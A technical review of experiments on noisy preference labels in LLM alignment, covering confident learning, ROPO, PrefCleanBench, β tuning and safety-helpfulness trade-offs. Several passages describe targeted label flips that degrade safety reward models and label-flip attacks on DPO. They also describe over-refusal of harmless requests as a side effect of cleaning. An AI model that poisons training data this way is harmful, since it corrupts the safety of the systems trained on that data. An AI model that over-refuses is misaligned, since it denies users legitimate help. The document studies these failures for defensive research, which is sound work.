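Keeping only unanimous ratings did worst, but it left at most about 260 answers, so too little data may explain the result. Keeping all ratings provided about three times as many ratings as averaging, yet did only slightly better. Comparing averaging with majority vote is more informative, because both leave at most one rating per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity nearly 50% more than majority vote did, which suggests that the minority's ratings carried useful information. Ali and colleagues measured only toxicity in this experiment, so the models may also have become less helpful.

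Majority votes can also be wrong in a systematic way. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites research on statements about a group whose members are a minority of the annotators. Suppose 20% of annotators belong to the group and find an answer demeaning, while the other 80% see no problem with it and prefer it. A majority vote approves the answer and hides the group's objection. A developer who keeps the individual labels can still give the group's labels more weight. Recruiting more varied annotators doesn't solve the problem by itself, because training can still reduce several acceptable answers to a single target (*Hidden Consensus*, 2026).

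Disputed pairs may also be the ones that matter most for the frontier. People are more likely to disagree about whether a model should name a singer's home town than about a pancake recipe. Removing disputed pairs would leave mostly distinctions that the model can already make. Classifiers trained on the 1,275 prompts that Ferrao and colleagues chose for difficulty compete with ones trained on far more data, although the descriptions of what users wanted contributed to that result.

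## Removing or flipping suspect pairs

Before removing or flipping wrong labels, a developer has to guess which ones are wrong. The guess is based on a second opinion about the two answers in a pair, which may come from the model in training, a group of reward models or a language model acting as a judge. A pair is suspect when the second opinion contradicts its label. The label may be wrong, but the second opinion may be wrong instead, and sometimes both answers are bad.

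### How to find suspect pairs

Researchers cleaned labels this way before preference training existed. *Confident Learning* (2019) describes a version for classifiers. The developer trains a model on part of the data, uses it to classify the rest, and counts how often it confidently predicts a class other than the recorded one. The developer uses these counts to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong, then drops the likely errors from the training data. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) explains that the method assumes the chance of an error depends only on an example's true class, not on its content.

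In ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, confident learning identified an estimated 645 images of missiles labeled "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so these labels were too broad rather than false. Removing suspect examples before training raised accuracy moderately. Cleanlab, the tool that flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, implements confident learning.

For preference pairs, developers use several signals.

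| Signal | A pair is suspect when |
|---|---|
| Loss | the model in training gives the recorded label a low probability |
| Reward gap | reward models trained on the same dataset score the chosen answer below the rejected one, or barely above it |
| Votes | most of a group of outside reward models prefer the rejected answer |
| Model judge | a language model such as GPT-4o scores the rejected answer higher |
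| Internal features | the features inside a reward model that track safety favor the rejected answer |

Qu and colleagues mention another method, PerpCorrect, which compares how surprising a language model finds the two answers.

Loss and reward gap depend on the labels that the developer wants to check. They can reveal labels that go against the general pattern of the dataset, but where most labels share the same mistake, the few correct ones look suspect. Outside reward models and judges can avoid this problem, but their scores reflect their own trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

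### Why DPO's loss is a poor guide

Suppose 60% of people prefer the better of two answers, and 30% of labels are flipped at random. The best DPO fit then gives the better answer a probability of 54%, by the formula for random flips, so a correct label has a probability of 54% and a wrong label 46%. The wrong label has the higher loss. But if the model underestimates the preference by 4 percentage points on both a correctly labeled pair and a wrongly labeled one, the two losses are equal.

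Liang and colleagues prove the general rule as Theorem 3.3 of *ROPO*. They compare a correctly labeled pair with a mislabeled one. The correct label is certain to have the lower loss only if the model's predicted probabilities are all within δ of the best fit, where

δ < (1 − 2ε) / 2 × (P₁ + P₂ − 1)

P₁ and P₂ are the shares of people who prefer the better answer in each pair. In the example, the limit is 4 points, which is hard for a half-trained model to meet. If 98% of people prefer the better answer in both pairs, the limit rises to 19 points. High loss therefore indicates errors more reliably on clear-cut pairs than on borderline ones, where random flips are most likely to hide which answer is better.

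Liang and colleagues avoid this problem with the mostly symmetric ROPO loss described earlier. The limit for its symmetric part is 50 points, however close the preference is. They tested the DPO and ROPO losses on summarization pairs with Llama 2 7B. Among the fifth of pairs with the highest DPO loss, about 34% had flipped labels. With the ROPO loss, the figure was 60%, which still left 40% of the suspects with labels that the experiment had not flipped. The experiments flipped either 20 or 40% of all labels, so choosing by DPO loss was at best 1.7 times as good as choosing at random.

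The full ROPO method alternates between training the model and dropping the pairs with the highest loss, usually the top 20%. It then makes new pairs for the dropped prompts by treating the model's own answers as worse than the original ones. The table shows win rates for a Mistral 7B model trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
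| ROPO loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| ROPO loss and removal | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| ROPO loss, removal and new pairs | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

With 40% of labels flipped, changing the loss added 3.7 points and removal added 1.7, although Liang and colleagues call removal the most effective part of the method. The new loss uses every pair and every label as recorded, so about two thirds of the combined gain came without any cleaning.

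A pair can also have a high loss because it is hard. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half of a dataset and measured the loss on the other half. Models learned the pairs in much the same order regardless of the random seed or training sample. Dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral 7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9%. Flipping the labels that a reward model rejected raised it only to 13.1%, and label smoothing raised it only to 12.7%.

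In a separate test, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, and the model did no better. This suggests that most of those labels were right. A third could still have been wrong, because flipping them all would then have added more errors than it fixed. The best share of the data to keep grew with model size, from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Model size doesn't affect whether a label is correct, so removal must have done more than eliminate errors. Changing the learning rate didn't prevent the harm from hard pairs, but β stayed at 0.01 in these tests.

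### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

The broadest comparison is PrefCleanBench, which Yeh and Li introduce in *Clean First, Align Later*. They applied 13 cleaning methods to four datasets. For each version of the data, they trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen answers, then ran one pass of DPO with β at 0.1. They scored the resulting model's answers to test prompts with a reward model not used in the cleaning.

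The votes came from six public reward models. Two methods kept only the 6,000 most complex or most varied prompts, without using the answers or labels. The difficulty methods measured how much a prompt helps a language model predict the answer. These are the average rewards, which can be compared only within a column.

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
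| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
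| Majority vote, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Keep varied prompts | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |
| Difficulty of chosen answer, remove | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
| Difficulty gap, flip | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of reward models rejected gave the highest reward on all four datasets. Removal beat flipping in 16 of the 20 cases where both treatments used the same signal. Flipping improved on the original labels in only 3 of 20 cases, two of them on HH-RLHF with labels chosen by vote.

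To find out why flipping did so badly, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts. Some users only said hello or asked something vague, and others requested product descriptions without providing product data. The answers to these prompts were generic or made up, so neither ranking was right. Some other flagged pairs had correct labels, which flipping made wrong.

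*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) offers a third treatment for such cases, handling each pair as correct, flipped or tied depending on the margin the model has learned so far. The method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

The PKU-SafeRLHF results are harder to explain. Flipping the pairs that most of the reward models rejected halved the reward, to 3.179, as might happen if most of those labels were right. Removing only the pairs that all six models rejected also halved it, to 3.273, yet removing the larger set, which includes those pairs, raised it to 8.478. Label errors alone can't easily explain this pattern. Two other reward models also gave low scores to the answers from the low-scoring runs, so the scorer isn't the cause. Unstable training might be, in which case the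 3.179 is weak evidence against flipping.

Majority-vote removal held up better in further tests. Yeh and Li repeated it with seven training algorithms besides DPO. One of these, robust DPO, scored below ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned datasets. Counting DPO, removal raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. They also tested removal with DPO on four other base models. Across all five models, removal helped in all ten tests on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of ten on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

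### What removal changes besides label errors

Keeping only complex prompts also raised the reward on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, although it used no information about the labels. Across the eight algorithms, it helped in 25 of 32 combinations. GPT-4o rated it slightly above majority-vote removal on those two datasets. It may have changed the share of wrong labels among the remaining pairs, but only by accident.

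Shorter training may explain part of this gain. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training pairs, which take roughly 2,500 steps at the benchmark's batch size of 64. If each of the 6,000 prompts has one pair, training takes only 94 steps. Stopping that early is a strong form of regularization, and a developer could do it with the original data. The mix of prompts also changed, and so did the reference model, because Yeh and Li repeated the imitation stage on each cleaned dataset. When they flipped pairs, this stage trained the model to imitate answers that annotators had rejected.

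Removal also makes preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose 80 of 100 similar labels favor refusing and 20 favor answering because people disagree. If the developer removes half of the minority's labels as suspect, though none are wrong, the share favoring refusal rises from 80% to 89%, and the margin that minimizes the loss rises from 1.39 to 2.08. Lowering β by a third would have the same effect on these pairs without changing the data.

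Yeh and Li kept β at 0.1 throughout the benchmark and report no control that removed the same number of pairs at random. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of removing errors from the effects of a smaller dataset or a change in regularization. Testing other values of β would have taken little compute. Voting on HH-RLHF took up to six hours on four GPUs, and one DPO run took up to an hour and a half, so about four more runs would have taken as long as the voting.

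They did vary how many pairs to remove, using the reward gap and the difficulty gap.

| Dataset | Signal | None removed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Reward gap | 6.001 | 6.143 | 5.931 | 6.333 | 6.057 |
| HH-RLHF | Difficulty gap | 6.001 | 6.060 | 5.784 | 5.817 | 5.798 |
| UltraFeedback | Reward gap | 4.109 | 3.992 | 3.889 | 3.842 | 3.731 |
| UltraFeedback | Difficulty gap | 4.109 | 4.165 | 3.719 | 3.708 | 3.992 |
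| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reward gap | 6.318 | 5.998 | 6.482 | 5.884 | 5.870 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Difficulty gap | 6.318 | 7.105 | 6.322 | 6.929 | 6.719 |
| HelpSteer2 | Reward gap | 6.509 | 5.657 | 6.534 | 6.401 | 6.544 |
| HelpSteer2 | Difficulty gap | 6.509 | 5.814 | 6.561 | 6.750 | 6.705 |

Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20 to 30% of pairs works best, which would match the estimated share of unreliable labels in HH-RLHF, but average reward peaks in that range in only three of the eight rows. The scores are also erratic. On HelpSteer2, removing 10% of pairs by reward gap lowered the reward by 0.85, and removing about 870 more pairs restored it. If chance can move a score that much, many of the smaller differences between the 13 methods are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

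The scoring model may also share the voters' preferences. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. Yeh and Li picked their six voters from the top of that leaderboard. GPT-4o is more independent, and it rated the majority-vote models at least as good as those trained on uncleaned data on 65 to 77% of prompts. But these figures count ties as successes, so a model only as good as the original would score 65% if 30% of comparisons were ties.

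### A test with random removal

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, compared their method with removing pairs at random. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then examined the models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that breaks the activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features correspond to recognizable ideas, such as refusing to give illegal guidance.

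Shi and colleagues looked for features whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected answers, and kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as strongly related to safety. They scored each pair by how much more these features favored the chosen answer, removed the lowest-scoring pairs, and trained new reward models on the rest. The table shows accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench.

| Reward model | Pairs removed by | None removed | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
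|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Chance | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| 1 billion parameters | Reward gap | 92.3% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| 1 billion parameters | SAFER | 92.3% | 93.1% | 94.2% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | Chance | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 94.1% |
| 3 billion parameters | Reward gap | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
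| 3 billion parameters | SAFER | 94.9% | 95.4% | 96.5% | 95.6% | 96.0% | 95.8% |

SAFER did better than random removal at every rate for both models, so a smaller dataset doesn't explain its gain. Removal by reward gap was hardly better than random removal. The peak at 4% is less certain. The test has 740 pairs, so the gain over no removal is 14 pairs for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one. The smaller model peaked at 2% with 64 features instead of 32, and at 8% with a smaller autoencoder.

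The gain might also come from the model refusing more often. Most of the test pairs favor refusing, and Shi and colleagues don't report results for harmless requests separately. In one of their examples, a user asks how to poison the atmosphere in a story, and the chosen answer gives writing advice while the rejected one refuses. The label is correct, but the pair has a negative safety score, and the method removes the lowest-scoring pairs. Removing many pairs like this would take away examples that teach a model not to refuse harmless requests.

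A few concentrated errors can do a lot of damage. Shi and colleagues used the same scores to find the pairs that most strongly favored safe answers, then flipped their labels. Flipping 0.5% of the dataset, or about 500 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 83.1%. Flipping 5% lowered it to 71.8%, while flipping a random 5% caused no loss. Changing β wouldn't undo this damage. If real errors were this concentrated, finding them would help a lot, but Shi and colleagues chose these flips to be harmful.

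### When flipping beats removal

Flipping keeps the prompts and the number of pairs the same, so it avoids some of the side effects of removal. Whether it helps depends on how many of the suspects are mislabeled. Suppose 25 of 100 pairs are suspects and the other 75 are labeled correctly, so removal leaves 75 clean pairs. If 60% of the suspects are mislabeled, flipping all 25 leaves 10 errors among 100 pairs, which are worth 64 clean pairs by the exchange rate for random flips. If 90% are mislabeled, flipping leaves 2.5 errors on average, and the data are worth 90 clean pairs. Flipping and removal are equally effective when about 73% of the suspects are mislabeled.

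Detection in practice may often fall short of that. In the earlier audit of HH-RLHF, only 64% of the most strongly disputed labels were plain human mistakes. That would favor removing suspect pairs over flipping them, and removal did work better in most of PrefCleanBench.

Flipping did help in one experiment. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on all of HH-RLHF and flipped the 25% of labels that it contradicted. They then ran DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with each set of labels. The win rate against the starting model was 51.0% with the original labels and 55.7% with the flipped ones. On summaries, flipping 20% of labels raised the win rate from 59.4% to 60.2%. With 4,000 test prompts per dataset, the gain on HH-RLHF is too large to be chance, but the gain on summaries could be.

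PrefCleanBench tested nearly the same method, flipping pairs based on their reward gap, and the reward on HH-RLHF fell from 6.001 to 5.248. The two experiments used different base models, judges and training lengths (four passes over the data in one and one in the other). Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

The gain Xu and colleagues found could come from stronger preferences rather than fewer errors. Flipping makes every label agree with the reward model, and this can act like lowering β, as majority relabeling does. Xu and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for both versions of HH-RLHF, so a lower β on the original labels might have helped as much. The method also reinforces errors that most annotators share, because it flips the few labels that contradict those errors.

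New labels have a much clearer effect. RLTHF is mainly designed to send human annotators the pairs that a reward model flags as doubtful. Xu and colleagues started with labels from GPT-4o mini and simulated the annotators with the flipped labels. Over five rounds without annotation, the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.7%. When the simulated annotators also checked 4% of the working sample in each round, accuracy reached 87.7%. Real annotators would probably help less, because the simulated ones always agreed with a similar reward model.

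### Twelve million uncurated pairs

Liu and the Skywork team tested removal and flipping on a much larger scale. They began with a reward model trained on a small seed dataset and added public preference pairs. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million pairs with their original labels didn't improve on the seed model. When the team kept only pairs that passed its checks, accuracy rose as the dataset grew. Adding failed pairs with their labels flipped raised accuracy further at every stage. In the final version, a model trained on 26 million curated pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, and adding flipped pairs from the discarded 14 million raised the average to 88.6.

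The improvement seems to have come mostly from human judgment. In an experiment on one round of curation, checking the added pairs with language models alone improved the score by 0.1 points, while human checking improved it by 2.3. Annotators added only 0.4 points when they saw just the conversation and the two answers, but 3.2 when they followed a full protocol that included search engines, code execution and guidelines for each pair. Human checking may be why flipping worked better here than in PrefCleanBench, where only models and formulas checked the labels.

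Random flips don't easily explain why 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement. At a flip rate of 30%, the exchange rate would make them worth 1.9 million clean pairs, far more than the roughly 80,000 in the seed dataset. Curated pairs from the same pool helped, so the public prompts and answers weren't useless. The problem more likely came from errors that don't average out, or from pairs in which neither answer was better.

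For reward models, this supports the limit hypothesis. Much more data of the same quality didn't make up for the bad pairs, and reward model training doesn't use β. Adding the flipped pairs also raised accuracy at picking the best answer by about 4 points for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which a shift toward caution wouldn't do. The evidence from trained language models fits either hypothesis, because neither Yeh and Li nor Xu and colleagues tried another β on the original labels.

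## Experiments that compare cleaning with tuning

None of the experiments below is a full matched-curve test, which would require training models on original and cleaned labels at many values of β and λ and scoring safety and helpfulness separately. PrefCleanBench changed the labels in 13 ways but kept β fixed. Cho and colleagues flipped 5 to 30% of the labels but also kept the PLC-DPO training recipe the same at every flip rate. Other researchers have varied β or scored safety separately, so their results cover parts of the test.

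### Raising β on noisy labels

Gao and colleagues at Google, who gathered the often-quoted error rates of 20 to 40%, ran an early comparison in 2024 on a model with only 770 million parameters. The model summarized Reddit posts and continued conversations from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The researchers treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the correct labels, so they could add errors at any rate. They used random flips, temperature noise or Gaussian noise, which adds a random error to each answer's score before the answers are compared. They then ran DPO with β at 0.5 and measured how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

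Each additional 10 percentage points of label errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The win rate was still above 50% with 45% of the labels wrong. Both hypotheses predict this accelerating damage. For small margins, random flips raise the effective β from 0.5 to 1.25 at a 30% flip rate, 2.5 at 40% and 5 at 45%. At those flip rates, the same guarantee requires 6, 25 and 100 times as much data as it would with clean labels.

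The three types of noise did similar harm at equal error rates, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters more than the type. But under all three types, most labels still favor the better answer, even when the prompt sounds alarming. The experiment therefore doesn't cover errors that depend on content, which can make most labels favor the worse answer.

Gao and colleagues then tried to repair the damage with stronger regularization. Raising β generally didn't help and sometimes made the summaries worse. More dropout lowered win rates significantly. This is what we would expect if flips already act like a higher β. With 40% random flips, training at a β of 0.5 resembles training on clean labels at a β of 2.5, at least for small margins, and training at a β of 1 resembles training on clean labels at a β of 5.

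The natural remedy to try is a lower β, but the researchers discuss only stronger regularization. Their noise settings suggest a value. On the summaries, a temperature noise scale of 0.9 produced 20% errors, and a scale of 3.9 produced 40%. With unlimited data, dividing β by 4.3, from 0.5 to about 0.12, would cancel the increase in scale. Data were fairly plentiful, at about 370,000 pairs if the researchers used every document, so a lower β had a reasonable chance of working.

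Filtering the data did help with temperature and Gaussian noise. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the true reward model was confident. At a confidence threshold of 80%, this removed more than half of the pairs but improved win rates on both tasks at every error rate. Filtering didn't help with random flips, because they were just as common among the remaining pairs. A threshold of 99% left too little data and hurt performance.

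A developer couldn't use this filter, because it relies on the same reward model that defined the correct labels, and anyone who had that model could correct every label instead. As with other pruning, the filter may act partly like a lower β, but Gao and colleagues didn't compare the two. They also didn't measure safety.

### When bad labels need a higher β

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) varied both β and label quality, so it comes closest to the matched-curve test. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model supervised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on school math problems. The small model wrote the solutions that Mistral first learned to imitate, so the reference model was flawed from the start. A second version of the small model then compared pairs of Mistral's answers. The researchers ran DPO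 on these unreliable labels, on labels from an oracle with access to the correct answers, and on an even mix of the two.

Lower β gave higher accuracy with the oracle's labels, but with the unreliable labels a low β made the model worse, and only a narrow range of high values improved it. Ye and colleagues also plotted accuracy against KL distance from the reference model, at β values of 0.03, 0.3 and 3. Models that moved further from the reference gained more accuracy with the oracle's labels, while with the unreliable labels, moving further mostly meant learning the small model's mistakes.

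This is good evidence for the limit hypothesis, though the experiment measured accuracy rather than safety and helpfulness. DPO with the unreliable labels did not match DPO with the correct ones at any β. The errors were systematic, since a small model tends to fail on the same kinds of problem, and random flips might have given a different result. The oracle also had the correct answers, which most cleaning tools lack.

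Pruning also helped, but it is harder to tell why. After one round of DPO, Mistral solved 32% of the problems when Ye and colleagues trained it on all the comparisons, and 36% when they used only the 15% in which the small model was most confident. Dropping 85% of the comparisons also cuts training steps by about 85%. Since moving too far from the reference model was harmful, stopping early on the full dataset might have given part of the same gain.

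A higher β also helped in *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), where a model judged its own answers, often with little ability to tell which was better. With β at 0.1, DPO produced a model that solved 5.1% of problems on the first attempt. The best setting, with β at 5, reached 13.6%, which was still below the result of imitating good answers. Retuning clearly mattered, but without a cleaner set of labels for comparison, we can't tell how much of the remaining gap came from label errors.

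Other results favor a lower β. In *β-DPO* (2024), pairs of similar quality worked best with a small β, as one would expect if their margins are small. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* reports that the best β fell as the researchers added low-quality answers to the data for the earlier imitation stage while keeping the preference pairs the same. A poor reference model is a reason to move further from it. Ye and colleagues also had a poor reference model, but their labels were too unreliable for a large move to be safe. A comparison of clean and noisy labels at a single β can therefore favor whichever happens to suit that β.

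Theoretical work also suggests that tuning and pruning each have drawbacks. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who flips a limited number of labels, choosing those that do the most damage. Extra regularization limits how far these flips can push the model, but it also pulls the model away from what it would have learned from clean labels. Removing suspect pairs works best when the attacker concentrates on a few influential pairs, but it introduces its own bias because it can also remove good pairs.

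### Repairing the demonstrations instead

In the math experiment, a high β preserved the errors of the reference model, and a low β added those of the labels. Ye and colleagues avoided this choice by using the comparisons to fix the solutions that Mistral had learned to imitate. They call this iterative label refinement (ILR), and each round works as follows:

1. Split the solutions into two halves and train one model on each half.
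2. Have each model write new solutions for the half it didn't see, so that it can't just repeat memorized mistakes.
3. Ask the unreliable labeler to compare each new solution with the old one.
4. Replace up to 15% of the old solutions, starting with the replacements in which the labeler is most confident.
5. Train a fresh model on the updated solutions.

The fresh model isn't penalized for moving away from the flawed reference model, so it can change a lot. Each wrong comparison keeps or adds one bad solution, but the data still improve as long as the labeler picks the better solution more than half the time. The table compares ILR with several versions of DPO on the math problems.

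| Method | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.9% |

Conservative DPO lost the least accuracy of the DPO methods, and robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO. The differences are small, but they fit the earlier finding that correcting for a uniform error rate doesn't help much when the errors are systematic.

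The labeler's comparisons contained useful information. When Ye and colleagues replaced solutions without consulting the labeler, performance fell on every task they tried. Part of the limit they found with DPO therefore came from the training method and the flawed reference model. A better method could get more from the same labeler without cleaner labels.

ILR also beat DPO on a mix of ordinary instructions and harmful requests, but that result is weak evidence about the safety-helpfulness frontier. GPT-4o compared answers to 300 ordinary instructions and 278 safety questions with reference answers, which were short refusals for the safety questions. A single win rate covered both sets. The safety questions also had no harmless counterparts that merely sounded dangerous, so the test could have missed over-refusal of such requests.

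Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with people, who had one or two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 instructions and tried DPO with β set to 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The model improved quickly at a low β but soon leveled off, and it improved slowly at a high β. ILR improved the model more than DPO did at any of these values. The results looked most like the simulations with poor demonstrations but reliable comparisons, so the workers were probably better at judging answers than at writing them.

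### Flips that cost safety but not reward

In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) randomly flipped preference labels and scored safety and task performance separately. Most of their experiments use simulated control tasks, such as steering a ball to a target or making a virtual ant walk. The simulated users have different goals for the agent, such as which direction to walk in, but the same safety limits. The method learns a set of skills from their comparisons. A controller then chooses among these skills to score well on a new task whose reward ignores safety. A regularization weight keeps the controller close to the learned skills, somewhat as β keeps a language model close to its reference model.

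As Lin and Brown flipped more labels, safety violations increased but task reward hardly changed. In a separate experiment, a higher regularization weight made the agents safer but less successful at their tasks, although success fell only slightly over a wide range of weights.

The design partly explains why the flips affected only safety. The agents received the new task's reward directly and used the comparisons only to learn safety, so label errors couldn't corrupt the reward. With DPO, a model usually learns both goals from labels. Using fewer comparisons also reduced safety much more than reward, which fits the idea that random flips act like a loss of data.

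Lin and Brown didn't vary label flips and regularization together, so their results can't show whether a higher regularization weight would have restored the lost safety. It might not have, because the weight pulls the controller toward the learned skills, and the flips may have made those skills less safe.

Lin and Brown did trace trade-off curves for a different change in the labels, in which one group of users supplied ten times as many comparisons as each other group. They used a simpler method that adds a reward learned from the comparisons to the new task's reward, with ten different weights that play the role of λ. Compared with balanced data, the imbalance moved the whole curve away from the ideal, so changing the weight couldn't make up for it.

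Averaged over the weights, reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93, where 1 is the score of a method that knows the safety rules. Violations rose from 0.35 to 0.45 of the level reached when agents ignore safety. Both measures got worse in four of the six tasks, and in the remaining two, one measure improved while the other got worse. Less data can't fully explain these results, because three of those four tasks had slightly more comparisons in the unbalanced version.

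None of the labels in that test was a mistake, so a search for errors would have found nothing to remove. The largest group wanted something different from what the new tasks required. The imbalance barely affected Lin and Brown's skill-based method, whose reward fell from 0.94 to 0.92 while violations rose from 0.02 to 0.03.

Shi and colleagues flipped preference labels chosen to make their reward models worse at judging safety. This left the models' accuracy on general chat intact, but the chat test doesn't measure over-refusal, so it covers only part of helpfulness.

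In a Hausa experiment, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) compared training on "gold" data alone with training on gold plus "silver" data, a term that usually means examples of less certain quality. After imitation training on the gold data, the model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding a DPO stage cut this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. DPO led to the same two figures when the silver data was included. The extra training stage therefore made a large difference, while changing the data made none. However, both DPO models refused every harmful prompt, so the test can't show which would do better on harder ones.

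### Clear labels and the same trade-off

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on labels selected to be clear. The experiment used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools such as email and medical records. Most of the requests are legitimate, and a safe model carries them out while avoiding harmful actions. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without giving the amount. One model guessed the new dose before safety training and asked the user for it afterward.

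Judge models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut trained on pairs whose scores differed by at least 2, using only safety labels, only helpfulness labels, first one and then the other, or the average of both. One judge supplied the training labels and another scored the result, so the evaluation was less likely to share the labels' mistakes. The table shows the published scores averaged over the four models and both judges.

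| Trained on | β | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness | 0.1 | 2.21 | 1.46 |
| Helpfulness | 0.05 | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety | 0.1 | 1.69 | 2.18 |
| Safety | 0.05 | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.1 | 1.83 | 2.05 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.05 | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Both at once | 0.1 | 1.71 | 1.97 |
| Both at once | 0.05 | 1.67 | 2.13 |

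Halving β during safety training raised safety by about 0.2 points and lowered helpfulness by the same amount. Across all models and training setups, gains in safety and losses in helpfulness fell near a single line (R² = 0.77). Training on both goals at once only produced other points near that line. GPT-5.1, whose attempts were in the training data, averaged 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.4 for safety, so better results were possible.

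Clear labels alone therefore didn't produce models that were both safe and helpful. The rule for selecting clear pairs, which required a gap of 2 points between average scores, may have contributed to this. By Plaut's typical scores, a refusal gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, an average of 1.5. Completing a task recklessly gets 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, an average of 1.5 to 2. A perfect attempt averages 3, at most 1.5 points more than either, so the rule excludes both comparisons. The remaining pairs would mostly contrast good attempts with ones that were neither safe nor helpful, and a model would learn little from them about how to combine the two goals.

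The selection also left only about 2,100 or 3,600 pairs, depending on the judge, for training on both goals, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 for a single goal. Plaut partly made up for this by training for three passes instead of one, but gives the shortage as a possible reason for the poor result.

Individual results don't always show a trade-off. When the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on both goals with β at 0.05, the scores GPT-5 mini gave it rose from 1.84 to 1.92 for helpfulness and from 1.06 to 1.46 for safety. With the judges' roles swapped and the same settings, safety also rose, but helpfulness fell from 2.32 to 1.75. The difference could come from the judge that scored the model or from the one that labeled its training data.

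Plaut tried only two similar values of β and three weights on safety (the two extremes and an even split). The line describes where these particular training runs ended up, and a frontier could lie beyond it. Plaut also didn't vary label noise, so the results can't show whether noisier labels would have led to a worse line or just to different points on the same one.

### What each experiment can show

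The table lists what each group of researchers changed and the most that their results can support.

| Source | Varied | Held fixed | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Error rate and type; separately, stronger regularization and filtering | Model size, training method | Stronger regularization doesn't repair noisy labels; a lower β remains an open question |
| Ye and colleagues | Label quality and β together | Reference model and task in the β tests | Changing β can't make up for systematic errors in math labels |
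| *Learning from Saturated Data* | β and other training settings | Source of the labels | Retuning helps a lot when labels are poor |
| Cho and colleagues | Flip rate, training method | PLC-DPO recipe | Which method copes best with flips at those settings |
| Lin and Brown, flips | Flip rate and regularization, separately | Reward for the new task | Random flips can reduce safety alone; whether retuning restores it is unknown |
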